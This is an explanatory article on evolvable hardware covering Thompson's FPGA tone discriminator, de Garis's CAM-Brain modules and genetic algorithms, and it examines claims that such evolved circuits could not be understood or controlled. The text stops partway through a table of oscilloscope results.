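# Evolved Circuits and the Claim That Their Builders Could Neither Understand nor Control Them

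## Evolving a circuit instead of designing it

Evolvable hardware is a field of electronics and computer science in which a search program modelled on natural selection, rather than an engineer, works out how to connect the parts of a circuit. It took shape in the early 1990s, after researchers noticed that a computer could rewire certain commercial chips repeatedly. The program tries thousands of circuits, keeps the ones that do a job best, makes altered copies of those and tries again. Some of the resulting circuits and small neural networks worked well, and their builders said openly that they didn't know how.

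Hugo de Garis, an Australian, headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto. He wanted to build an artificial brain from many small neural networks, each evolved separately. He described this plan in *An artificial brain* and again in *CAM-Brain: ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, which gave 2001 as the finishing date. In an article for *Times Higher Education*, he wrote that he had the idea of evolving a chip's wiring in the summer of 1992. The article ends with the possibility that "godlike brains" may one day decide to exterminate humanity.

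Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, was much more cautious. He reached the idea independently a few years later. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, the journalist Gary Taubes reports that Thompson thought the idea was nothing special and that making it work was the tricky bit. Thompson made it work and wrote up his research in his doctoral thesis, *Hardware Evolution*, in late 1996. His best-known circuit, the tone discriminator, distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He told Taubes that his work had no bearing on conscious machines.

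### What engineers normally do

To design a circuit without simplifying the physics, an engineer would have to solve equations for the electrical behaviour of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it, all together, which nobody can do. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes what engineers do instead. They break the system into parts small enough to understand one at a time, and restrict how the parts can affect each other so that the interactions are understandable too. Then they treat the finished parts as building blocks and repeat the procedure one level up.

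A transistor can carry a smooth range of voltages, but a digital designer treats it as a switch that is either on or off. This is accurate only once the voltage has settled, so the designer has to stop the rest of the circuit from reacting to a signal that is still changing. Designers usually do this with a clock, a regular pulse that lets signals move on only at fixed moments. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) states the general rule that designers must suppress in the hardware whatever their model leaves out, or the model will be wrong.

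Conventional design has drawbacks. Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, note that digital circuits tend to need more components than analogue ones for the same computation. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, hypothesise that engineers using conventional methods never consider most possible circuits. But a designed circuit comes with an explanation, because the engineer needed one to build it, so somebody can usually say what a given part is for.

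### A genetic algorithm on six bits

A genetic algorithm searches for a design without needing the explanation. It scores many candidate designs, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. John Holland first described the method in the 1960s, and *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the standard procedure. A toy problem that illustrates it, also the teaching example in *Overview of Genetic Algorithms* (2025), is to find a string of bits with as many 1s as possible.

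Four random six-bit strings might be 110100, 001011, 010010 and 000100. The algorithm selects strings by a single score called fitness, which in this example is the number of 1s in the string. The four strings score 3, 3, 2 and 1, an average of 2.25.

The algorithm then selects parents at random, with better odds for fitter strings. For example, it might draw 110100 twice, 001011 and 010010 once each, and 000100 not at all. It then cuts each pair at a random point and swaps the tails, which is called crossover. Finally, it flips an occasional bit at random, which is called mutation.

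| Parents | Cut after | Offspring | After mutation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110100 and 001011 | bit 3 | 110011 | 111011 | 5 |
| | | 001100 | (no change) | 2 |
| 110100 and 010010 | bit 2 | 110010 | (no change) | 3 |
| | | 010100 | 010000 | 1 |

The average is now 2.75 and the best string has gone from 3 to 5. One mutation helped and the other did harm. Harmful mutations are far more common with real circuits; de Garis put them at 99 per cent of all mutations in his *Times Higher Education* article. The search still makes progress because a rare improvement is copied more often than its rivals, and after some generations its descendants fill the population.

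The procedure needed only the scores, and never used a reason why one string beats another. This hardly matters with six bits, since there are only 64 possible strings and anyone can see what is good about 111011. It matters more when the string stands for something else. In Mitchell's example, every two bits encode one move of a robot (forward, back, left or right), so 200 bits encode a route of 100 moves, and fitness depends on how near the robot ends up to an exit. The string is then a genotype, because the algorithm mutates and recombines the bits but scores the behaviour they produce.

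For a circuit, the genotype encodes the wiring. Gordon and Bentley recommend scoring the result "according to what it does, not how it does it", which separates the method from the engineer's procedure. Somebody still has to decide what counts as good behaviour and how to score it, but nobody has to know what sort of circuit would achieve it. De Garis built a philosophy of engineering on this point and called it complexity independence.

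### From bits to a working chip

The field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, made this practical. It is a chip whose cells and connections a user sets by writing bits to its memory. Taubes explains that manufacturers bought FPGAs for prototypes and early production runs because they could correct a mistake by sending new bits instead of paying for a new chip.

Thompson used the XC6216, a chip made by Xilinx. It has 4,096 cells in a square grid, and in his experiment each cell exchanged signals only with its four immediate neighbours. Some of a cell's bits set which neighbours' signals it takes in, others set the logical function it applies to them (AND, OR and so on), and the rest set what it sends out on each side. Thompson gave the algorithm one corner of 100 cells, each described by 18 bits, for a total of 1,800. Writing those bits to the chip's memory creates the circuit. No setting can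 damage this chip, so even a random string gives a circuit of some kind, though usually a useless one. There are about 10<sup>542</sup> possible strings, too many to try.

The computer then feeds test signals to the circuit, measures the output, turns the measurement into a fitness score and moves on to the next genotype. De Garis named the two ways of doing this. In extrinsic evolution the candidates exist only in a computer simulation, and the experimenter puts the winner on a chip at the end. In intrinsic evolution every candidate runs on a physical chip.

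A simulator contains only the effects that its programmer put into it. Sekanina's *Evolutionary hardware design* points out that the simulator can always reproduce an extrinsically evolved circuit, however baffling it is, so whatever makes the circuit work must be somewhere in the program. There is no such guarantee for an unconstrained circuit evolved on a chip. The cells of an FPGA are small groups of transistors that amplify very strongly, and they behave as logic gates only while the designer's rules hold. Without those rules, selection will favour any physical effect that raises the score, including in-between voltages, delays of a few billionths of a second and stray influences between neighbouring cells.

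Simulation doesn't guarantee a tidy result either. Before the tone discriminator, Thompson and colleagues ran a simulated experiment with 100 logic gates. They gave each gate its own random delay of between 1 and 5 nanoseconds and aimed for an output that oscillated at 1 kHz, which is extremely slow for gates that fast. After 40 generations the best network ran at about 4 kHz, still too fast but some 4,500 times slower than the best network in the random starting population. Fitness was still rising, but they stopped the run because the simulation took too much computer time.

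The researchers could explain roughly how the network worked. Trains of pulses at slightly different frequencies combined into a much slower rhythm, as two guitar strings slightly out of tune produce a slow throb. But they could not point to the part responsible. The effect occurred throughout the network, and a program that searched for separate modules found none. When they gave the gates new random delays, the network did no better than a randomly generated one.

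So a circuit evolved without physical silicon can still lack recognisable parts or depend on accidental details of the place where it evolved. Gordon and Bentley argue that, in principle, a sufficiently careful simulation could represent any kind of circuit, and that the outcome is limited by how many of the usual design rules the experimenter keeps. In practice, detailed simulation of semiconductor physics takes so much computing time that experimenters who want to include the physics use a real chip.

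De Garis mostly evolved artificial neural networks. These consist of simple units, each of which adds up the signals it receives from other units, weighting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result. The network's behavior depends on its connections and weights, which a genotype can encode just as it can encode a chip's settings.

### Four claims in one

The claim that the builders of evolved circuits could neither understand nor control them combines at least four claims: that the builder does not understand the circuit, that nobody could understand it, that nobody can predict what it will do outside the tests it has passed, and that nobody can control what it does. None of these follows automatically from the one before, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

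The builder's own lack of understanding is the easiest to establish, because he admitted it. *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997) quotes Thompson as saying of the tone discriminator, "I don't have the faintest idea how it works." But the quote shows only what Thompson himself understood at the time. His colleague Paul Layzell was already building a circuit board to take the measurements that the chip itself didn't allow.

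Some researchers made, or nearly made, the much bolder claim that nobody could ever understand such a system. De Garis (1991) wrote that one could build artificial nervous systems even though their dynamics were "(probably) too complicated to be analyzed". Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, told Taubes that with evolved robots "you can't analyze how they work". Thompson's puzzlement in 1997 is weak support for this claim. A good test would be a long and competent attempt at analysis, and even then the verdict would depend on what counts as understanding. If it requires finding a function for every part, the analysis of the simulated oscillator failed, even though it explained the mechanism.

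An evolved circuit's fitness reflects only the conditions that the experimenter tested, so it may not predict how the circuit will behave under others. Gordon and Bentley give the example of a circuit with 80 inputs, each of which can be 0 or 1. At a million tests a second, trying every combination once would take about 38 billion years. Designed chips have the same problem. Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher in computer architecture, reminded Davidson that nobody tests every possibility inside a microprocessor either, which is why the bug in Intel's Pentium chip came to light only a year after the first Pentium was made.

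Marchal is right about testing, but the comparison omits that the designer of a digital chip can also reason from the design rules. If the gates settle before each tick of the clock, and the manufacturer guarantees that they will within a stated temperature range, then the logic holds even for inputs nobody has tried. Nobody can make that argument for a circuit evolved without those rules. According to Davidson, Harvey and Marchal agree that exhaustive testing, under all the likely inputs and conditions, would make such chips safe regardless of how they work inside. But if a circuit has many inputs, testers can only try a sample and trust that it behaves similarly on the rest.

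Finally, control can exist without understanding. People bred faster horses and heavier cattle for centuries before anyone knew what a gene was, and Taubes compares the genetic algorithm to this breeding because the experimenter knows in advance what he wants. Understanding can also exist without control, as when an astronomer predicts a comet's path decades ahead but can do nothing to change it. Marchal's answer to a faulty evolved circuit was to add the fault to the fitness test and evolve a better one, as a breeder would. That works only if somebody notices the fault and can still take the circuit out of service. Removing a circuit is trivial with a chip on a laboratory bench, because each circuit ceases to exist as soon as the computer writes the next string of bits to the memory.

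## De Garis's evolved brain modules and his case for not understanding them

De Garis thought that ignorance about his circuits was unavoidable in building anything as complicated as a brain, and that engineers should accept it rather than expect more work to remove it. He gave his reasons in the 1996 paper on CAM-Brain, his artificial-brain project. The paper ends with a prediction of artilects, artificial intellects far above the human level, but his argument is about engineering.

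De Garis expected that within a decade or so engineers would be building systems molecule by molecule, with a trillion trillion components in each. He argued that nobody could design such a system but somebody might still evolve it, because a genetic algorithm needs only a fitness score. As long as that score keeps going up, "the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant", a property he called complexity independence. He called building complex systems this way evolutionary engineering, and conceded that it "may not be good science, because its products tend to be black boxes".

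### What complexity independence assumes

The first step is right, because a program that compares two scores works the same way whether the scores belong to strings of six bits or to networks of a billion neurons. The conclusion about black boxes is also reasonable, as long as it keeps the word "tend". Selection will keep a tangled circuit that scores 90 over a tidy one that scores 89, but that doesn't settle whether anyone could understand the tangled one.

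The weak point is the condition that fitness keeps rising. A system's complexity does not affect how the algorithm compares two candidates, but it may greatly affect how often a mutated copy beats its parent and how long each test takes. If improvements become too rare, the search stalls. An engineer can ignore the system's complexity while evolution is working, but he cannot use complexity independence to predict when it will work.

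De Garis's forecasts show how much he was assuming. On his workstation in 1995, growing and testing one four-neuron network took 6.6 minutes, so 100 generations of ten candidates took 4.6 days. Special hardware would cut that to 50 seconds. He scaled the time in proportion to the number of neurons and estimated nearly five months for a million neurons on ten machines. With the faster machines he expected by 2001, a billion neurons would take 19 months.

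The calculation uses ten candidates and 100 generations at every network size, so he in effect assumed that a network of a billion neurons would need no more generations than one of four. But he called the figures lower bounds, because they left out human thinking time and the extra time needed to evolve a brain in stages.

De Garis also expected large networks to evolve well. In three dimensions, each neuron could have hundreds of synapses, the junctions where signals pass from one neuron to another. Cutting one synapse would hardly change the network's behaviour, so small mutations would have small effects, and genetic algorithms work best under that condition.

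De Garis tested part of this by evolving two neurons to form as many synapses as possible in spaces of different sizes. Doubling the space roughly doubled the number of synapses. He called the test crucial and wrote that a bad result would have made the whole project doubtful. But because fitness was just the number of synapses, the result showed that there was room for more connections, but not whether evolution could get a larger network to do anything more difficult.

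### GenNets and the first CAM-Brain

His confidence came from his work as a doctoral student in Brussels, where he evolved the connection weights of small neural networks that he called GenNets. He first used them to make a pair of simulated stick legs walk. He then gave a simulated four-legged creature named Lizzy a separate GenNet for each behaviour, such as turning left, pecking at food or mating. Other GenNets detected the strength or frequency of a signal, so that Lizzy could approach prey and run from predators. He wrote that virtually all his attempts to evolve a network succeeded.

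Every new GenNet slowed the simulation down. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *Using Evolvable Hardware Techniques to Build a 75 Million Neuron Artificial Brain*, put the practical limit at about a dozen on the Macintosh de Garis was using. (Michael Korkin ran the project's hardware side at Genobyte, a company in Colorado.) De Garis wanted thousands of GenNets, so he looked for a kind of network that special hardware could grow and test very fast.

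De Garis chose cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update their states at every tick of a clock. A fixed rule determines each cell's new state, based only on its current state and those of its immediate neighbours. With suitable rules, trails of cells can grow across the grid, branch, collide and carry signals, much like nerve fibres.

De Garis wrote the rules by hand, with some help from software. Finding suitable ones was laborious, as the two-dimensional version needed more than 11,000 and the three-dimensional version had over 160,000 by April 1996. The genetic algorithm varied only the sequence of growth instructions (extend, turn left, split and so on) that travelled down the trails, and had no influence on the rules. So a great deal of human design went into even the lowest level of a system that was said to be too complex to design.

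### Growing a module

That many rules would not fit on a chip, so the group switched to a much simpler model called CoDi-1Bit. "CoDi" is short for "collect and distribute", and every signal is a single bit. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) describe the model and the modules they evolved with it in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*.

A module occupies a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 automaton cells, 13,824 in all, each with six neighbours. Opposite faces of the cube join up, so a branch that grows out of the top comes back in at the bottom. The genotype has 91,008 bits. Six growth bits for each automaton cell, one per face, account for 82,944 of them. The remaining 8,064 are exactly seven for each of the 1,152 places where a neuron can go. This fits de Garis and Korkin's description, in which one bit sets whether a neuron is there and six set whether signals arriving at each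 face count for or against firing.

Growth begins at the neurons. If the growth bit on one face of a neuron is 1, the blank automaton cell next to that face becomes part of an axon, which carries signals away from the neuron. If the bit is 0, the neighbour becomes part of a dendrite, which carries signals towards it. At each later tick, a blank cell that touches a branch joins it if the growth bit on the touching face is 1, and stores the direction of the neighbour it grew from. Growth continues for several hundred ticks, until the branches have no more room.

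The genotype is therefore more like a set of local directions for growth than a wiring diagram. One has to run the growth process to find out what network it produces. Flipping one bit can block a branch and everything that would have grown beyond it, leaving the space for another neuron.

In the signalling phase, which comes next, a signal travels along an axon until the axon meets a dendrite. It then crosses over and follows the stored directions back to the dendrite's neuron. There it adds one to a counter or subtracts one, depending on the sign of the face it arrives at. When the counter exceeds a threshold, usually 2, the neuron sends out a 1 and the counter resets to zero.

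To score the module, the experimenter feeds streams of bits into chosen points on the cube and compares the output with the stream he wanted. A typical run used 30 to 100 candidates over 200 to 600 generations, so producing one module could mean growing and testing up to 60,000 networks. On the CAM-8, a special computer from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a run took up to 69 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days.

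### An evolved XOR

One of the first modules was an exclusive or, usually written XOR, which should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. De Garis and colleagues wrote that a failure at something so simple would have cast doubt on the whole approach. They tested each candidate with all four combinations of inputs, holding each combination steady for 64 ticks, and counted the correct output bits. The best module behaved as follows:

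| Input A | Input B | Wanted output | Evolved output | Correct bits out of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1s | 1s | 0s | 0s, except for a 1 at tick 8 | 63 |
| 1s | 0s | 1s | seven 0s, then 1s | 57 |
| 0s | 1s | 1s | eight 0s, then 1s | 56 |
| 0s | 0s | 0s | 0s | 64 |

The total is 240 out of 256. A perfect score was impossible, because signals need time to cross the cube.

The outputs alone suggest why 16 points are missing. Input A seems to take effect at tick 8 and input B at tick 9. When both are on, A switches the output on for a single tick before B cancels it. So an outsider can work out something about the module without looking inside it, although the table doesn't show which neurons do the cancelling.

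The search took about 20 generations with a population of 15, or some 300 candidates, which is very few for a genotype of 91,008 bits. De Garis and colleagues suggest that there may be so many possible solutions that the search soon finds a reasonable one. If so, a long genotype is no obstacle in itself, which supports complexity independence. But XOR is one of the easiest functions in electronics. An engineer can build it from four standard gates, though nobody would have drawn the design that evolution found. To support the claim that evolution can build what people cannot design, a module would have to perform a task at which designers have failed, and none of the modules in the paper did.

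### The line-motion detector

The group considered a module for detecting a moving line its most significant result. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had won a Nobel Prize for discovering neurons in the cat's visual system that respond to lines with particular orientations and speeds, and De Garis and colleagues wanted to evolve something similar.

Each module had a 12 × 12 grid of inputs and was tested in two ways. In one test, a line moved down the grid as each row of inputs fired in turn, starting again at the top every 12 ticks. In the other, 12 randomly chosen inputs fired at each tick. Fitness depended mainly on how many more 1s the module put out for the moving line than for the random inputs. The reported module put out 35 more over 90 ticks. After several hundred generations, the five best modules scored between 29 and 35, even though the random inputs were different each time.

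They then wrote that "we have no idea how the circuit does what it does". They called this the great strength of the method, which in their view offered "superior engineering, but inferior science". They thought that once engineers could produce modules by the thousand, only a few die-hard analysts would want to know how each one worked.

The paper doesn't establish that the engineering was superior, because it doesn't compare the module with a human-designed detector. It is also unclear what the module detected. The two tests didn't include a line that was stationary, vertical, moving upwards or moving at another speed, so a module that responded to any pattern repeating every 12 ticks might have scored just as well. More tests or an explanation of the mechanism could have settled the matter, but the authors reported neither.

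Another module shows that such a gap can remain despite a perfect test score. Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999), in *CoDi Technique*, evolved a memory unit that was supposed to switch on after four consecutive pulses at one input and off after four at another. It passed all 32 tests, none of which had been used to evolve it. The researchers then found that three pulses also worked and two almost did, which they called an interesting property. In a robot it might have been a fault, if two or three pulses could arrive by accident. They discovered it by trying inputs that the specification had left out, without understanding the circuit.

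### Could anyone have understood a module?

Sean McLennan criticised the "no idea" passage almost immediately, in a paper for Douglas Hofstadter's class on hope and hype in artificial intelligence at Indiana University. In *Building Artificial Brains*, McLennan (1999) took de Garis to mean that cognitive science would one day produce cognition and still have little understanding of it, and thought this too strong. Users would know the structure of every module in full detail and could, in theory, record every signal in the machine. Nobody could make sense of all that data by eye, but McLennan could easily imagine a die-hard analyst finding a way to do it by computer. He added that scientists can often reproduce something before they can explain it.

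McLennan was clearly right that the modules' workings were accessible. A CoDi-1Bit module is completely digital, and its builders wrote the rule that every automaton cell follows, so its behavior couldn't depend on some unnoticed physical effect inside a chip. The builders lacked an account of the module short enough for a person to use, and McLennan didn't try to produce one. His paper shows that analysis could be attempted, but it doesn't show that the attempt would have succeeded.

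De Garis's position was also less absolute than it sounds. In an email that a correspondent forwarded to a mailing list in February 2000, he repeated that he had no idea how his evolved circuits worked, because each one was too complex and there would be too many of them. The second reason concerns the effort of analyzing them all, not whether any one module is intelligible. It is a fair reason if the plan is to use 64,000 modules and replace any that malfunction, but it would be a poor reason to leave a single important module unexamined.

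More recent work suggests that a cellular automaton nobody designed in detail can still work in a way people can understand. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained cellular automata to compute logic gates and add binary numbers. They used gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each number in the rule to reduce the error, whereas a genetic algorithm tries random changes. Their 8-bit adders got at most 7 of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs wrong. The researchers could also describe how the automata add, with the carry spreading across the grid as a wave that takes about 3.5 steps per bit. It helps that everyone already knows how carrying works and what to look for.

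### Where fitness stopped rising

By the end of 1998 the group had direct evidence about the condition that complexity independence depends on. A timer module that had to output thirty 0s, twenty 1s and twenty 0s reached a perfect score in about 150 generations, and in about 50 generations when the researchers packed in more neurons. They then tried a longer pattern with five blocks, and the score levelled off at 95.7 per cent of the maximum after about 100 generations. Most of the errors occurred where the output had to change.

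De Garis and Korkin later described a general limit on what a module could do. When they asked a module to follow an irregular curve, it followed fairly well for a limited time and then lost it. They called the amount one module could manage its evolvable capacity. De Garis and colleagues had already admitted that not all modules evolve as one would wish, and suspected that one-bit signals were partly to blame. De Garis's doctoral networks had used signals of 8 to 10 bits and had evolved remarkably well, "but even then there were limits". De Garis (2002) devoted a paper, *Evolvability limits*, to the evolvable capacities of a new neural model for a second machine.

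As a remedy, De Garis and Korkin planned to cut a long curve into slices of time and evolve a separate module for each slice. When a task was too complex for evolution, a person would divide it into simpler parts, as conventional engineers do for the same reason. Complexity independence therefore held only inside a module, for tasks within that module's capacity.

### The part that people had to design

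People also had to decide what the modules were for. De Garis and colleagues state that evolution can produce a complex function without advance knowledge of how to achieve it, "as long as the desired input/output function is known". They called the person who had to know this function for each module an evolutionary engineer, and estimated that thinking up a module's function, inputs, target output and fitness measure would take about half an hour. Brain architects, working above these engineers, would decide which modules the brain needed and how to connect them. De Garis and Korkin estimated that 64,000 modules would occupy a team of 16 for two years.

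So the planned brain was only partly a black box. Its builders would have had a diagram showing each module's intended function and connections, but they would not have known how each module worked, or what would happen when thousands of imperfect modules exchanged signals that no fitness test had included.

McLennan thought the plan contradicted itself. The group held that a module of about 1,000 neurons was far beyond human design, yet it expected people to design the architecture for 32,000 of these modules, which he considered much harder. He found it odd that nobody seemed to have thought of evolving the architecture as well, though de Garis had. The 1996 paper mentions evolving the connections between modules, but leaves open whether to evolve two modules together or to freeze one before starting on the next. De Garis wrote that his philosophy was to build the tool first and then play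 with it.

Yudkowsky (2000), a writer on artificial intelligence, made a related criticism on a mailing list. He pointed out that the human brain has hundreds of regions with different local structures, an elaborate plan for how they communicate, and learning processes that draw further detail from the surroundings. Unless de Garis could build as much richness into his network, Yudkowsky argued, he would end up with "a big honkin' earthworm". On this view, neither the number of neurons nor the speed at which a machine can evolve them matters much.

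De Garis came close to agreeing in his email replying to somebody else twelve days later. He called putting 64,000 modules together his biggest challenge and expected it to give him headaches. He had no experience of multi-module systems yet. But he insisted that "brain building will certainly NOT be random", since people would specify the functions and the overall design. An online profile titled *Hugo de Garis* quotes him as saying that we still have no idea how the brain works, and that real artificial intelligence would probably have to wait for detailed brain scans.

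De Garis had even less to offer on learning. CoDi-1Bit modules did not adapt to experience once they had evolved. De Garis and colleagues speculated that signals circulating inside a module might serve as a memory. They sketched a test in which a module would learn to associate a bell with meat, like Pavlov's dogs, but did not report evolving a module that could do this.

These replies leave complexity independence with a smaller role than it had in the 1996 paper. The idea was supposed to let people build brains without understanding them. In practice it covered only the insides of the modules. The hard question of what a brain's parts should do and how they should fit together was left to people who admitted they didn't know the answer.

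### What became of the project

The goal of a billion neurons by 2001 dated from 1993. According to a December 1997 message titled *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, the new CAM-Brain Machine was to be ready by the summer of 1998, and the group expected to have a brain architecture of 10,000 modules for it by the end of that year. Genobyte completed the first machine in 1999, and research with it began that December.

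The machine contained 72 Xilinx chips from the same family as the one Thompson used. Genobyte used them as ordinary digital logic to run the automaton quickly, whereas Thompson had let evolution exploit whatever the silicon would do. Each chip held 192 automaton cells, so all 72 together held exactly one module. The brain itself would be a large memory, from which the machine would load each module in turn, update it and store its signals. By November 1999 the planned capacity was 64,640 modules with 74.5 million neurons, about 7 per cent of the original goal, but nobody had evolved the modules to fill it.

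*Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller, de Penning and colleagues, 2001) reported the first results from the hardware itself. A complete run, with 100 candidates over 100 generations, took a few seconds, a great improvement on 69 minutes. The billion-neuron brain was due that year, but the experiments were still on single modules, which de Garis and his colleagues wrote had to evolve well enough before anyone could build a brain from them.

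The brain was meant to control Robokoneko, a robot kitten about 25 cm long with 23 motors. The group chose a kitten partly to attract media attention, which would help bring in funding. De Garis told Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, that he would consider the robot a success if it could amuse an average person for half an hour.

Evolving the robot kitten's movements on a real robot would have been far too slow, and a full simulation was also too slow. McLennan reports that the group instead simulated a simplified kitten made of blocks and set the starting genotypes by hand to approximately the right values. By March 1999 the block kitten could walk, veer left and do a breast stroke. In early 2001 de Garis and Korkin still expected the real robot to be running around the laboratory in about two years.

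Money problems ended the project before then. In 2000 de Garis had moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, which bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reposted de Garis's account of what followed. At first the machine kept cutting off the building's power. It worked properly after a move to a better building, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and the colleague who had designed the hardware switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in the middle of 2001. This is one side of a bitter dispute. De Garis says that he saw the machine running for only about a month, and that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

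Only four of the machines existed, and in 2002 de Garis supposed that most of them were unused. His group had turned to quantum computing, which he expected to test every possible genotype at once and so make evolutionary search unnecessary. By 2004 he had returned to evolved modules. *MULTI-MOD* (de Garis and Batty, 2004) presented software for controlling an artificial brain of 10,000 modules from a PC.

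## How Thompson's tone discriminator was evolved

Thompson's tone discriminator had 100 cells, one input and one output, making it far smaller than a planned brain of 64,000 modules. Thompson evolved it on the silicon itself, without the rules that keep a chip digital. He used a pre-release XC6216 and described the result as the first circuit evolved directly on an FPGA.

### A slow task for fast parts

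The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between two levels, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. Thompson wanted the output to go to 5 volts for one frequency and 0 volts for the other as soon as the tone began. He meant this as a first step towards pattern recognition, but also mentioned that such a circuit might decode data sent down a telephone line as two alternating frequencies.

The task is trivial with a clock. As Davidson explains, a designer would count the clock's ticks between one peak of the wave and the next, and get ten times as many for the slower tone. Without a clock, a designer could add a resistor and a capacitor outside the chip and use the time the capacitor takes to charge. Thompson allowed neither method, and evolution also could not use the flip-flop in each cell, a small circuit that stores one bit.

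That left 100 cells, each of which passes on a change in less than 5 nanoseconds. One cycle of the 10 kHz wave lasts 100,000 nanoseconds, and one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a million. Thompson put the difference in speed between the cells and the tones at five orders of magnitude. A signal would take at most half a microsecond to pass through all 100 cells in a row, which is only a two-hundredth of a cycle of the 10 kHz wave.

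Cells joined in a ring that keeps inverting its own signal form a crude clock called a ring oscillator. But a ring of 100 cells would run at 1 MHz or more. Slowing it to 10 kHz would take about 10,000 cells, over twice as many as the whole chip has. Davidson reports that Thompson thought a ring oscillator was unlikely to evolve because it would need far more than 100 cells.

If a cell took one second to respond instead of 5 nanoseconds, the two waves would have cycles of about five and a half hours and a little over two days. That gap is very large, though Taubes overstates it by comparing the task to telling a year from a decade using only the second hand of a watch. Thompson writes that many people thought the task impossible. He had some reason to disagree, since his simulated oscillator had already produced a slow rhythm from fast gates.

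### Breeding the circuits

The algorithm started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string listed the cells row by row from the bottom, with 180 bits to a row, so a crossover after bit 900 joined the bottom half of one parent's circuit to the top half of the other's. Crossover had a probability of 0.7. The best individual of each generation was copied unchanged into the next, a practice called elitism, and offspring filled the other 49 places.

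Thompson chose the parents by rank. The best circuit had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one, regardless of how much higher it scored. This keeps selection pressure constant throughout a run, even when the scores are nearly the same.

Each new genotype had 2.7 mutations on average, or about one for every 670 bits. Thompson arrived at this number through a theory of Inman Harvey's and a little experimentation. The theory borrows a formula from research on the evolution of molecules, which Thompson and colleagues had set out in 1995:

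m = ln σ / l

Here m is the highest chance of mutation per bit at which a population can keep its best genotype, l is the number of bits, and σ is how strongly selection favours the best genotype over the average of the others. If σ is 2 and l is 1,800, the limit is about 0.7 mutations per genotype. Above that, mutation destroys good genotypes faster than selection can copy them.

Thompson's rate was almost four times this limit. But the formula assumes no crossover, which can rid offspring of a harmful mutation that one parent carries. It also doesn't account for bits that have no effect. For these reasons the 1995 paper recommended between one and five mutations per genotype. Only 32 of the 100 cells in the finished tone discriminator mattered, so on average only about one mutation in each new genotype would have hit one of them.

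Harvey expected the strings in a genetic algorithm to become similar early on and then change together as the search moved through the possible designs. In the usual picture, the strings start out scattered across all the possibilities, and the search is mostly over once they become alike. Thompson's results were consistent with Harvey's expectation. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, but Thompson found that his population had become a genetically similar "species" before its fitness began to rise.

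Such a population can keep changing because some mutations alter the genotype without affecting the score. Thompson and colleagues give the example of two bits that score a point only if both are 1. Changing 00 to 01 doesn't raise the score, but one more mutation can then produce 11. In a string of 1,800 bits, there may be very long sequences of such harmless changes, so a population that seems stuck may still be getting closer to an improvement.

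### How a circuit earned its score

To test a circuit, the computer reset the chip, wrote the 1,800 bits to its memory and played ten tones of half a second each. Five were at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in a new random order each time and with no gaps between them. An integrator, a simple analogue circuit that adds up a voltage over time, gave one reading for each tone. The reading was proportional to the average output voltage while the tone lasted. Thompson then calculated:

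fitness = 1/10 × | k<sub>1</sub> × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k<sub>2</sub> × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The constants were k<sub>1</sub> = 1/30730.746 and k<sub>2</sub> = 1/30527.973. They differ by less than 1 per cent, and Thompson set them so that a circuit that passed its input to its output would score zero. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could give the high voltage for either tone. Thompson wanted to allow as many solutions as possible, since that makes one easier to find. The 1/10 only changes the scale, and because he selected by rank, it did not affect which circuits had offspring.

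Apart from its constants, the score measures the gap between two average voltages, which ranges from 0 to 5 volts. A circuit stuck at 5 volts has a gap of 0. So does one that copies its input, since a square wave is high half the time and averages 2.5 volts at either frequency. A circuit that holds a steady 5 volts for one tone and copies the other has a gap of 2.5 volts, half the maximum, even though it doesn't yet do the job.

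The test had to give credit for partial solutions. In earlier experiments Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a 1, and these experiments failed. He warned that designing a suitable test can be difficult. De Garis's complexity independence applies only while fitness keeps rising, and fitness rose in this experiment because a person had found a way to measure very small improvements.

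Testing one circuit on ten half-second tones took five seconds, so testing 50 circuits took 250 seconds, and 5,000 generations took 1.25 million seconds, or about fourteen and a half days. Thompson gives two to three weeks for the whole experiment, which includes some time for calculating and saving data. He was busy with another project, so the run took up none of his working time. He didn't know whether shorter tests would have been enough. Half a second contains about 500 cycles of the slower tone, far more than the finished circuit needed, but averaging over less time might have let noise hide the early circuits' slight advantages.

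### What the oscilloscope showed

Thompson kept an oscilloscope connected to the output and photographed the best circuit's trace at various stages. The times in this table include only the five-second tests.

| Generation | Days of testing | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | steady 5 volts | steady 5 volts |
| 220 | 0.6 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
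| 650 | 1.9 | high, with occasional pulses to a low voltage | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | 3.2 | almost perfectly steady 5 volts | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | 4.1 | mostly high, with strange waveforms | mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | 8.1 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 10.1 | steady 0 volts | steady 5 volts |

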